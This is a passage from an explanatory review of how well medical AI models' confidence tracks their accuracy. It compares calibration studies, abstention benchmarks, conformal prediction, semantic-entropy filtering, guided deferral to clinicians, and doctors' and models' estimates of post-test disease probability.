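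| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 / 0.176 | 0.740 / 0.206 | 0.755 / 0.140 | 0.767 / 0.098 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 / 0.208 | 0.790 / 0.168 | 0.779 / 0.119 | 0.826 / 0.122 |

Gemini 3 Pro provides the best evidence for repeated runs. Gemini was the most accurate of the four models, but its first stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The agreement between its runs separated them fairly well, and the hybrid did better still. A clinic that relied only on Gemini's stated confidence might have concluded that the model had no useful signal. That conclusion would have been nearly right for GPT-4o, since every method gave a weak result for that model.

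Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception to the pattern, because its first stated confidence had a higher AUROC than any of the scores from 20 runs. Han and colleagues suspect that this is due to chance. With 94 cases, chance could also explain several of the other differences. For example, the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini's hybrid score (0.731 to 0.920) and simple agreement (0.682 to 0.897) mostly overlap.

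The researchers also devised the hybrid after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so they call for a test on new ones. Part of its better calibration is arithmetic, because multiplying a confidence by a share of runs can never raise it. That helps any overconfident model, whether or not the reductions fall on the wrong answers. Still, the hybrid had a better Brier score, which also reflects discrimination, than first stated confidence for all four models. The score fell from 0.229 to 0.163 for Gemini and from 0.230 to 0.185 for GPT-5.

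Repeated runs are slow. One GPT-5 answer took an average of 71 seconds, and 20 answers run in sequence took about 29 minutes. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results, but ten still took GPT-5 nearly 16 minutes. That may be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist will read tomorrow, but it is less practical for the cyclist waiting to hear whether to go back to hospital. A company could shorten the wait by running the answers in parallel at the same total cost.

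Repeating a question also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemini's most common answer over 20 runs was right in 72.3% of cases, slightly below the 74.5% for its first answer. Han and colleagues suggest that its errors were systematic, so further runs repeated them. Kim and colleagues' trick questions produced the same kind of error. Fazla and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable on altered image questions.

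### Other models and other people

The ECEs for stated confidence in Han's study are large, but models can look much better calibrated on written questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* gave each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of medical exam questions. The sample contained 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

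| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

An average gap of 6 points is small enough to be useful. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, so a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. However, the study does not report AUROC, and a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence identifies none of its errors, as in the invented example of model C.

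Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on MedMCQA, at 0.060, but its ECE was 0.340 on the ultrasound cases, where its accuracy was 48.9%. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.127 to 0.468. The two studies used different prompts to ask for confidence, but a change this large suggests that the models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. A model can therefore look well calibrated on questions it finds easy but be badly overconfident on harder material, where a doctor most needs a warning.

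People are not reliable judges of their own answers either, so perfect self-knowledge may be too strict a standard for models. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared several chatbots with members of the public in five studies, which involved predicting American football results and Oscar winners, guessing what sketches depicted, and answering two sets of trivia questions. Overconfidence was common in both groups, but neither was overconfident on every task.

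In the sketch game, people correctly guessed an average of 12.4 drawings out of 20 and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT-4 did about as well, with 12.5, but estimated 16.1. On one set of 22 trivia questions, people were underconfident, getting 11.5 right and estimating 9.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also underconfident, with 16.2 right and an estimate of 15.1, while ChatGPT-4o got 13.8 right and estimated 17.2.

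People's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their right trivia answers from their wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.57 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the sketches, people scored 0.79 and the chatbots came close. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged fewer than one correct guess in 20 drawings but estimated afterwards that it had got 14.4 right. Even so, it tended to be more confident about the few drawings it got right, with an AUROC of 0.74.

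After the sketch game, people's estimates of their scores were closer to the truth than their predictions had been, while both chatbots' estimates were further from it. This difference bears on whether a chatbot could learn from its mistakes during a consultation. The trivia results were less clear. On the first set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates were more accurate after the task than before it, and people's were not. On the second, the estimates of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were less accurate afterwards, while people's may have been slightly more accurate. None of the tasks was medical and the participants were not clinicians, so the studies do not show how a model's confidence compares with a doctor's. They do undermine the idea that an overconfident model must have poor self-knowledge.

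### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The methods so far take a finished model and look for the best way to read its confidence. Researchers can also train a model to estimate how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models, using questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The medical questions came from MedMCQA. The training works as follows:

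1. The researchers give the original model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to the correct option. If the correct letter gets 70%, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.7.
2. They give a copy of the model the same question, with an instruction to estimate how likely it is to answer correctly instead of answering.
3. A small added component, called a probe, combines the numbers in the copy's final layer into one estimate between 0 and 1.
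4. They measure the squared difference between the estimate and the recorded accuracy, then adjust the probe and a small set of extra weights in the copy to reduce it. They repeat this for 80,000 to 100,000 steps.

The copy makes its estimate before the model answers, so it has to judge whether the model knows the answer rather than check a finished answer for mistakes. The training also leaves the copy unable to answer questions, so a hospital using this method would need the original model to make the diagnosis and the copy to estimate its reliability.

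Yax and colleagues held out whole topics for testing. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on these topics was 0.04, or almost none. After training, the correlation between the probe's estimate and accuracy was 0.73. The comparison changed both the training and how confidence was measured, so some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number. Even so, a correlation of 0.73 on unfamiliar topics is good evidence that these models contain information about their reliability that is missing from their stated confidence.

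The trained estimates followed the model's accuracy on questions similar to the training questions. On less similar questions, they mainly followed how heavily the model's probabilities concentrated on one option, correct or not, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency.

Suppose a model answering a question with four possible diagnoses gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others. Its output consistency, on a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (total concentration), is 0.88 whether or not the favoured diagnosis is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that diagnosis is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. An estimate based on consistency would therefore be almost the same for a well-founded diagnosis and a confident mistake.

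Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA and tested it on medical topics it had not trained on. The model's confidence estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were close to the truth on questions it reliably got right, but far too high on many it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

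The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested models across subjects. Models trained on arithmetic followed their accuracy on new arithmetic questions, but followed consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every subject. Models also learned to follow consistency earlier in training than accuracy, and that ability carried over to new material, while the ability to follow accuracy was largely limited to questions similar to those used in training. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal sign that distinguishes a false belief from a true one held equally firmly.

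A probe trained on general exam questions would probably give a hospital a quick estimate of the signal it can already get by running the model repeatedly. To detect confident mistakes, the probe may need training on cases with known diagnoses that closely resemble those the hospital expects. The models tested were small and answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. A hospital also cannot add such a probe to a closed model.

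*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) describes models, called ConfiDx, that were trained to recognise when the evidence in a patient's record leaves the diagnosis uncertain. On hospital notes from the MIMIC database, the best model without this training, DeepSeek-R1-70B, recognised such uncertainty with an accuracy of only 0.057. After training, the same model reached 0.658, and the weakest of the trained models reached 0.594. Training also raised diagnostic accuracy by more than two thirds, from a low base of about 0.2.

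These are large gains in an ability that Griot and colleagues found almost absent in GPT-4o, and they suggest that at least some of the deficiency comes from how companies train models. But part of the improvement may come from the models learning how this dataset labels uncertainty, and a score of 0.658 still leaves about a third of the judgments wrong. Recognising that a record is inconclusive is also a different skill from predicting one's own mistakes.

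### What an average can hide

Each of these results is an average over many questions and may not hold for every group of patients. Five of the seven errors in Nazzal's study involved patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline and some conflicting signs of depression. In the nine trials with such patients, GPT-4.1 nano was right 44.4% of the time, and its average confidence was 72.8%. In the reverse cases, with moderate evidence of depression and some signs of Alzheimer's, it was right every time, but its average confidence was only slightly higher, at 75.6%.

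Conflicting evidence, unlike missing evidence, did not significantly lower the model's confidence. The remaining two errors also involved patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline, but with information missing. So in all seven errors, the model misdiagnosed probable Alzheimer-type decline as depression. A doctor who trusted those answers might treat the patient for depression and delay investigating the dementia.

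The ECE does not show this failure at all, although the model was overconfident by 28 points on one kind of patient. Across all 108 trials the ECE was 0.151, exactly the amount by which the model's accuracy exceeded its average confidence. The two figures can match only if accuracy was at least as high as confidence at every confidence level. The model therefore appears cautious throughout, because the failing cases shared their confidence levels with patients it diagnosed correctly, and the correct diagnoses outnumbered the errors.

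The evidence for this failure is thin, because the nine trials involved only three patients. Even if every trial used a different patient, a model with a true accuracy of 72.8% would get four or fewer of the nine right about one time in fifteen. Nazzal also singled out this group as the worst of twelve. The balanced cases make chance a less likely explanation, since the model leaned towards depression there as well, but only a larger set of patients could show how often the failure occurs.

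The MedMCQA study found a similar problem between specialties. The average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A hospital that chose a model by its overall ECE would miss this difference. The study overstates the consequence when it equates an ECE of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which can also arise when a model assigns 60% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time.

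The causes of the difference are uncertain. Some specialties may have had harder questions. Some may have had questions with disputable official answers, and a model would count as overconfident for choosing a defensible alternative to one of those. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance would also produce some spread. The study's recommendation to report calibration separately for each specialty is sound, but Nazzal's failing group is much narrower than a specialty and would not show up in an overall figure for neurology or psychiatry.

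Finding such a group takes many cases with known diagnoses. A hospital would need roughly 100 different patients to estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points in a group where the model is right half the time. Nazzal's design has twelve groups with a correct answer, so checking all of them that closely would take about 1,200 patients for a single choice between two diagnoses.

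## The case for building the safeguard around the model

A hospital will seldom have 1,200 confirmed diagnoses for each choice a model might face, so it has to decide how to use the model's answers before it knows where the model fails. Some researchers therefore put the safeguard in the system around the model. They argue that, however well the model's confidence reflects its accuracy, safe use requires an explicit way for it to decline to answer, a confidence threshold based on the harm a mistake could cause, and a clinician who takes over cases below that threshold. Without these, a chatbot that gives a 60% chance that the cyclist's wrist is unbroken may tell her that it is unbroken, because nobody has set a threshold above 60%.

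### The confidence an answer needs

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and silence scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Answering therefore scores better than silence only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the answer is as well as on the patient. If the cyclist has a scaphoid fracture and the chatbot tells her nothing is broken, the bone may never heal. If it wrongly sends her for another scan, she loses an afternoon. A clinic that set the penalties for these errors at 9 and 1 would want the model to be 90% sure before reassuring her, but only 50% sure before recommending the scan.

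Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models keep making things up. When a benchmark counts only right answers, a mistake scores the same as "I don't know", so *c* and the threshold are both 0. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question still gains a quarter of a point on average. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and companies that develop models to do well on such benchmarks will favour the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose that questions state a threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, so at a threshold of 90% a mistake loses 9 points.

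The proof that guessing is the best policy under accuracy-only scoring fits GPT-4o's reluctance to choose "I don't know" on MetaMedQA, where declining an answerable question earned nothing. But it doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from that scoring. A model may also answer because it can't distinguish its guesses from its knowledge, in which case penalising wrong answers wouldn't help.

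The formula also uses the true chance of being right, which may be far from the confidence a model states. A hospital can correct for overconfidence by finding in its records the stated confidence at which 90% of past answers were right, which may be 98% rather than 90%. There may be no such level, as with the invented models A and C, which gave every patient the same confidence. The safeguard therefore still needs some signal from the model of which answers are more likely to be right.

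### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the cut-off and comes with a mathematical guarantee. It returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of just one, and the set is larger when the model is less certain.

Suppose a hospital has a calibration set of 19 past wrist patients with confirmed diagnoses, and wants its sets of possible diagnoses to include the right one 90% of the time. The hospital runs the model on each past patient and records the probability the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis. The three lowest probabilities are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.22. The hospital uses the second lowest, 0.15, as its cut-off. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

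| Diagnosis | First new patient | Second new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Scaphoid fracture | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Sprain | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Broken radius | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Inflamed tendon | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Resulting set | Scaphoid fracture | Sprain, scaphoid fracture, broken radius |

The hospital might let the model diagnose the first patient and refer the second to a doctor, along with the three diagnoses to consider.

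The guarantee comes from counting. With the new patient, there are 20 people. If she comes from the same population as the others, she is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the hospital ranks everyone by the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. Her set misses the right diagnosis only if she ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%. (The conformal literature calls the other 90% "coverage", which is not the same as the share of cases a system answers itself.)

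The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. But a poor model often gives the right diagnosis a very low probability, which lowers the cut-off until the sets include almost every diagnosis and are useless.

The method assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. The 19 patients might have come from an emergency department, where doctors had examined each wrist and described what they found. People at home would leave out much of that detail, and the model might then assign the right diagnosis a probability below 0.15 in far more than a tenth of cases. The hospital couldn't detect this from the sets alone, so it would have to collect confirmed diagnoses from the new patients and set the cut-off again.

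Even for similar patients, 90% is an average. If nine in ten patients are adults whose sets include the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and one in ten are children whose sets include it 45% of the time, the overall figure is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the model answers alone. Suppose 50 of 100 patients get a set with one diagnosis, which is right for 42 of them, and the other 50 get larger sets that include the right diagnosis for 48. The sets include the right diagnosis for 90 of the 100 patients, but the model's single-diagnosis answers are right only 84% of the time.

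### Offering models the option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, combined conformal prediction with an explicit option to abstain. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses 1,007 medical licensing questions from MedQA and 1,000 clinical questions from AMBOSS, a private collection. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most important fact, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini chose and removed the facts. The researchers used 30% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, with a target of 90%.

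Machcha and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, and four closed OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They left out OpenAI's reasoning models because conformal prediction needed token probabilities, which OpenAI does not provide for those models. They conclude that the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a fact did, while larger models, worked examples and step-by-step prompts made little difference.

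Uncertainty is measured here by the size of the conformal set, which can grow simply because there is one more option to include. With a step-by-step prompt on MedQA, GPT-4.1 nano's sets contained all five options before the option to abstain was added and all six afterward. Some of the more accurate models showed the opposite of the headline result. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1's average set grew from 1.94 options to 2.05 when it could abstain, but to 2.65 when a fact was missing. The sets for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B also grew more with a missing fact than with the option to abstain, as a clinician would want.

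The effect on right and wrong answers matters more to a patient than the size of a set. Machcha and colleagues count an abstention as a wrong answer, so their accuracy figures penalise models for declining to answer. The table below covers MedQA with a plain prompt, and its fourth column shows right answers as a share of the questions each model answered.

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstentions, complete questions | Accuracy on questions answered | Abstentions, key fact missing |
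|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 38.2% | 61.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.1% | 13.1% | 63.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 2.7% | 70.6% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 1.3% | 67.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 0% | 80.0% | 0% |

With the option to abstain, Qwen2.5 7B went from 54 right and 46 wrong answers per 100 complete questions to 38 right, 24 wrong and 38 abstentions. Losing 16 right answers to avoid 22 wrong ones is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three quarters of the credit for a right one. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, the model's score improves from −360 to −178, but answering nothing would score 0. Llama and Phi-4 rarely abstained, and the answers they did give were no more accurate than before.

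GPT-4.1's abstention rate of zero should be interpreted with caution. All four OpenAI models have a rate of zero in every condition, even GPT-4.1 nano in conditions where its accuracy was little better than chance, and Machcha and colleagues do not explain why. The experiment may have recorded abstentions incorrectly. The prompt may also have discouraged them, since it told models to make their best effort and select the correct answer, and mentioned no penalty for a mistake.

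The evidence that prompting makes little difference is also weaker than it looks. Models given the step-by-step prompt were told to reason but also that they only needed to output the option, so some may have written no reasoning. Worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on incomplete questions from 13% to 29%, while its rate on complete ones fell slightly. But abstaining was the right answer in about a quarter of the examples that came with incomplete questions and in none of those that came with complete ones, so the model may have copied the examples instead of noticing what was missing.

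Annotators judged that a clinician would have declined to answer 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Giving a model the option to abstain is a necessary first step, but these models seldom used it when they should have.

### Rejecting answers that vary

A hospital can also decide for the model, by rejecting questions on which its answers vary too much. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times, and each model then grouped its answers by meaning. The filter calculated the semantic entropy of these groups and rejected any question whose entropy exceeded a cut-off. The researchers measured accuracy on a separate answer, which they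 generated with little randomness.

They used base-10 logarithms, so their scale runs from 0 to 1.18. In both invented wrist examples, seven of ten runs gave a scaphoid fracture. The first example scores 0.27 because the other three runs all gave a sprain, and the second scores 0.41 because they gave three different diagnoses. A cut-off of 0.3 would accept the first and reject the second.

| Model | Highest entropy accepted | Coverage | Accuracy on questions answered |
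|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No limit | 100% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 70.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 47.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No limit | 100% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 88.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 70.7% | 68.3% |

The 65.9% and 68.3% figures follow from the study's subtotals and stated gains, but its combined totals give 62.9% and 63.8%. GPT-4o answered as many questions at a cut-off of 0.6 as GPT-4.1 did at 0.3, so a hospital would have to set the cut-off separately for each model.

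GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 24.6 points at the stricter cut-off, but it answered fewer than half of the questions, and most of those were easier ones. Of the 706 questions, 375 asked only what type of scan the image was, which plane it showed or which organ was in it. These made up 294 of the 334 questions that GPT-4o still answered. This change in the mix would have raised its accuracy to about 69% even if it had answered each kind of question only as accurately as before. The other 7 points or so came from rejecting its worse answers within each kind.

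The filter helped least with the questions closest to diagnosis. At the stricter cut-off, GPT-4o answered 11 of the 125 questions that asked what was abnormal in an image and got 4 right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got 3 right, a lower accuracy than without the filter. Even at the overall accuracy of 76.3%, answering does more good than harm only if a mistake does less than about 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A 90% threshold corresponds to a mistake doing nine times as much.

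The computation cost about 72 cents per question for GPT-4o, mostly for comparing the answers with each other, and took about six seconds when the steps ran in parallel. Wienholt and colleagues write that the risk from errors the model repeats every time would come close to zero only if a hospital restricted the system to a closed set of vetted questions and answers.

A fixed rule can cover some of these repeated errors. For example, a clinic could send every patient with a normal wrist X-ray and pain over the scaphoid to a doctor, even if the model rates a fracture as very unlikely. Such a rule needs no confidence figure, but someone has to foresee the problem and write it.

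### Giving the doctor reasons with the case

When a model defers a case, it can simply mark the case as uncertain or also give the reasons for its uncertainty. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that gives reasons, an approach they call guided deferral. A small open model reads written MRI reports of the lower back and judges whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the spine. It gives its best reason for and against each finding, followed by a probability. In one example, the report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve but never names the condition, and the model gives a 60% probability that the condition is present.

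The system also has a second estimate, from a separate classifier that uses the model's internal values, much like the probe of Yax and colleagues. The system treats estimates near 50% as the least certain and defers those cases first. To measure performance, the researchers deferred more and more cases and averaged the accuracy on those that remained. The average was 0.988 when the system used the model's stated probability and 0.997 when it used the classifier's estimate.

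Both figures are high partly because about 95% of the findings were absent, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 0.95. The shortfall from a perfect score is more informative, and the classifier cut it to about a fifth of its original size. The measure averages over every possible coverage, so a hospital can't use it to work out how accurate the system would be at the coverage the hospital chose.

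The same imbalance distorts the ECE. Most cases fall into the group with the lowest probabilities and dominate the average, which can hide poor calibration among the few patients who have the condition. Strong and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups more weight, and the classifier's calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.08.

They tested the guidance on twenty researchers who had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialise in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 findings, out of 540, that the system was least certain about. Participants answered first. They saw the model's reasons only if they disagreed with it, and could then change their answer. With guidance, all twenty became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answer also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

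This is encouraging evidence that a doctor can use a model's reasons even when its diagnosis is unreliable. However, under the study's design, participants who made the same mistake as the model saw no guidance and had no chance to correct it. Spine specialists might also gain less because they would start from a higher level. The model worked from a radiologist's written description, so the study does not show whether guided deferral would work for a model that reads the scan itself.

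### When doctors decline and models do not

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how doctors and models use the same option to abstain. Five models each answered 3,800 German medical exam questions. Ten physicians and nine models, including those five, then graded the answers. The graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

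Physicians abstained more often as the questions became harder, from a median of 2.7% for the easiest group to 13.7% for the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and only GPT-5 Nano's rate rose noticeably on the hardest questions, to 1.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models whose grades came closest to the physicians', never abstained in 19,000 ratings each. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained most often but agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

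Gemini 3 Flash's grades matched the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time on a core set of 200 questions, almost as often as an individual physician agreed with colleagues (88.3%). About one grade in eight still differed from the consensus. Abstaining would have sent these cases to a person for review, but the model did not abstain on any of them.

The comparison does not show that physicians know their limits better. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, so they had good reason to abstain on other subjects, whereas a general model has no specialty. The difficulty groups came from the physicians' own ratings, so their abstentions were more likely than a model's to follow those groups. Abstention rates on the hardest questions also varied widely among physicians, from 7.5% to 41.3% across the middle half of the panel. Philipp and colleagues say that the study is not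 a matched test of calibration. They measured how often graders abstained, not whether the graders would have misjudged those answers.

### Systems that defer too much

A system that deferred every case would never make a diagnostic error, so a low error rate alone is poor evidence of a good safeguard. Philipp and colleagues want systems to defer the cases they are likely to get wrong, rather than simply abstain more often. They recommend reporting error rates at each level of coverage and checking whether deferred cases contain more errors than the rest.

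Qwen2.5 7B is an example of how such a check works. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 54% to 62%. Random abstentions would have left its accuracy unchanged, so the model tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. But it would have got about 42% of the declined questions right, assuming the option to abstain didn't change its other answers. The invented model B deferred only one correct diagnosis in five.

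Deferring too often also causes harm that the simple threshold leaves out, because it scores each deferral as 0. A patient who waits for a doctor may get worse, and the doctor has less time for others. Strong and colleagues justify deferral partly on the grounds that it saves clinicians time and reduces their fatigue, but a system that defers most of its cases does little of either.

If deferring loses *d* points, answering is better whenever *p* is greater than (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). When a mistake loses 9 points, the threshold is 90% if deferring loses nothing, 80% if it loses 1 point and 50% if it loses 4. A hospital with a radiologist on duty could therefore set a higher threshold for the cyclist's wrist than a remote clinic where she would wait two weeks for an opinion, even if both used the same model.

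## Whether models know what a test can rule out

A deferral threshold is only as reliable as the probability a hospital compares with it. After a normal scan, that probability depends on how likely the disease was beforehand and how often this kind of scan misses it, neither of which the image shows.

### The arithmetic of a normal scan

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both describe the test, but a patient wants to know her own chance of being ill. That chance is called the pre-test probability before the result and the post-test probability after it.

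Suppose a scan has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of the disease. About 200 are ill, and the scan misses 40 of them. It correctly clears 760 of the 800 healthy patients. Of the 800 patients with normal scans, 40 are therefore ill, so the chance of disease after a normal scan (the post-test probability) is 5%. If the patients had more worrying symptoms and a pre-test probability of 50%, the scan would miss 100 of 500 ill patients and clear 475 of 500 healthy ones. The post-test probability would then be 100 in 575, or about 17%. After the same normal result, a doctor could reasonably close the case at 5% but order further imaging at 17%.

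A likelihood ratio shortens the calculation. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, which become 0.21 to 1, or a 17% chance. A ratio near 0 means that a negative result almost excludes the disease, and a ratio of 1 means that it changes nothing. Clinicians often skip the multiplication and use Fagan's nomogram, which *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes. On this chart, a straight line through the pre-test probability and the ratio points to the post-test probability.

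In the cyclist's case, it is easy to confuse the share of fractures that an X-ray misses with the chance that a patient with a normal X-ray has a fracture. Dietrich and colleagues cite a miss rate of roughly one fracture in six, and *Reducing time from presentation to diagnosis of scaphoid fractures* estimates that the first X-ray finds about 75% of fractures. Among patients with a suspected scaphoid fracture, the chance of a fracture after a normal X-ray is about 10%, according to *Can we avoid casting for suspected scaphoid fractures?* Research cited in *Auditing the Early Management of Suspected Scaphoid Fractures* found a fracture in only 6% of patients whose doctors suspected one, probably because hospitals differ in whom they count as suspected. A chatbot that quoted the miss rate to the cyclist would describe X-rays accurately without telling her how likely she is to have a fracture.

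### Practitioners and models on the same five cases

Doctors find these estimates hard too. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. They estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They did this for four patient cases and a fifth case that gave figures for an imaginary disease. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

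The practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by two to ten times, before and after testing. In one case, a 35-year-old smoker had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. Based on the evidence, her chance of pneumonia was 25% to 42% before an X-ray and 10% to 19% after a negative one. The median practitioner estimated 80% and 50%, and 72.5% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics despite the negative X-ray. Adam Rodman, a doctor who later gave the same cases to a language model, warned in Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities* (2023) that overestimating risk after a negative test can lead to more tests and too much treatment.

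In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 each case 100 times and compared its answers with those from the survey. When estimating the probability of disease after a negative test result, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners in all five cases. For pneumonia, its average error was 10.7 percentage points, compared with 39.5 for the practitioners, but its median estimate of 25% was still above the correct range.

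Some of that advantage arose because GPT-4's answers varied much less than the practitioners', and wide variation raises the average error even when the typical answer is no worse. In a case about a possible urinary infection, the correct pre-test probability was at most 1%. GPT-4's median estimate of 26% was further off than the practitioners' 20%, but its average error was smaller.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the cases with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. They found that it performed similarly to GPT-4 and was modestly better overall. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives the individual estimates. o1-preview did worse than GPT-4 at estimating the chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray, with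 a median estimate of 28.5% and an average error of 14.8 points.

A final estimate can be close to the truth for the wrong reasons. To check how much weight the practitioners gave each test, Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's estimates before and after the result. The last two columns below show the same ratios for the models. These are rougher because they were calculated from median estimates, not from each run separately.

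| Negative result | Published evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Mammogram for breast cancer | 0.05 to 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.14 | about 0.3 |
| Exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 0.51 to 0.56 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Urine culture for urinary infection | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

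The practitioners gave the negative X-ray about the right weight, but their final estimate was wrong because they started at 80%. GPT-4 made two errors that partly cancelled out. It started at 72%, also far too high, and then lowered its estimate too much after the negative X-ray. With the correct ratio, its 72% would have fallen only to 46%. If it had started in the correct range and used its own ratio, it would have ended between 4% and 9%, below the true figure. A model that gives a negative result too much weight could falsely reassure a patient whose risk it had estimated correctly before the test.

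For the stress test, GPT-4's median estimate wrongly rose after a negative result, from about 3% to 5%. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) points out that a useful test has a negative likelihood ratio below 1, so a negative result has to lower the probability. The estimate from o1-preview correctly fell from 5% to 2%. The practitioners' worst result was for mammograms, where their median estimate was 5% both before and after a negative result.

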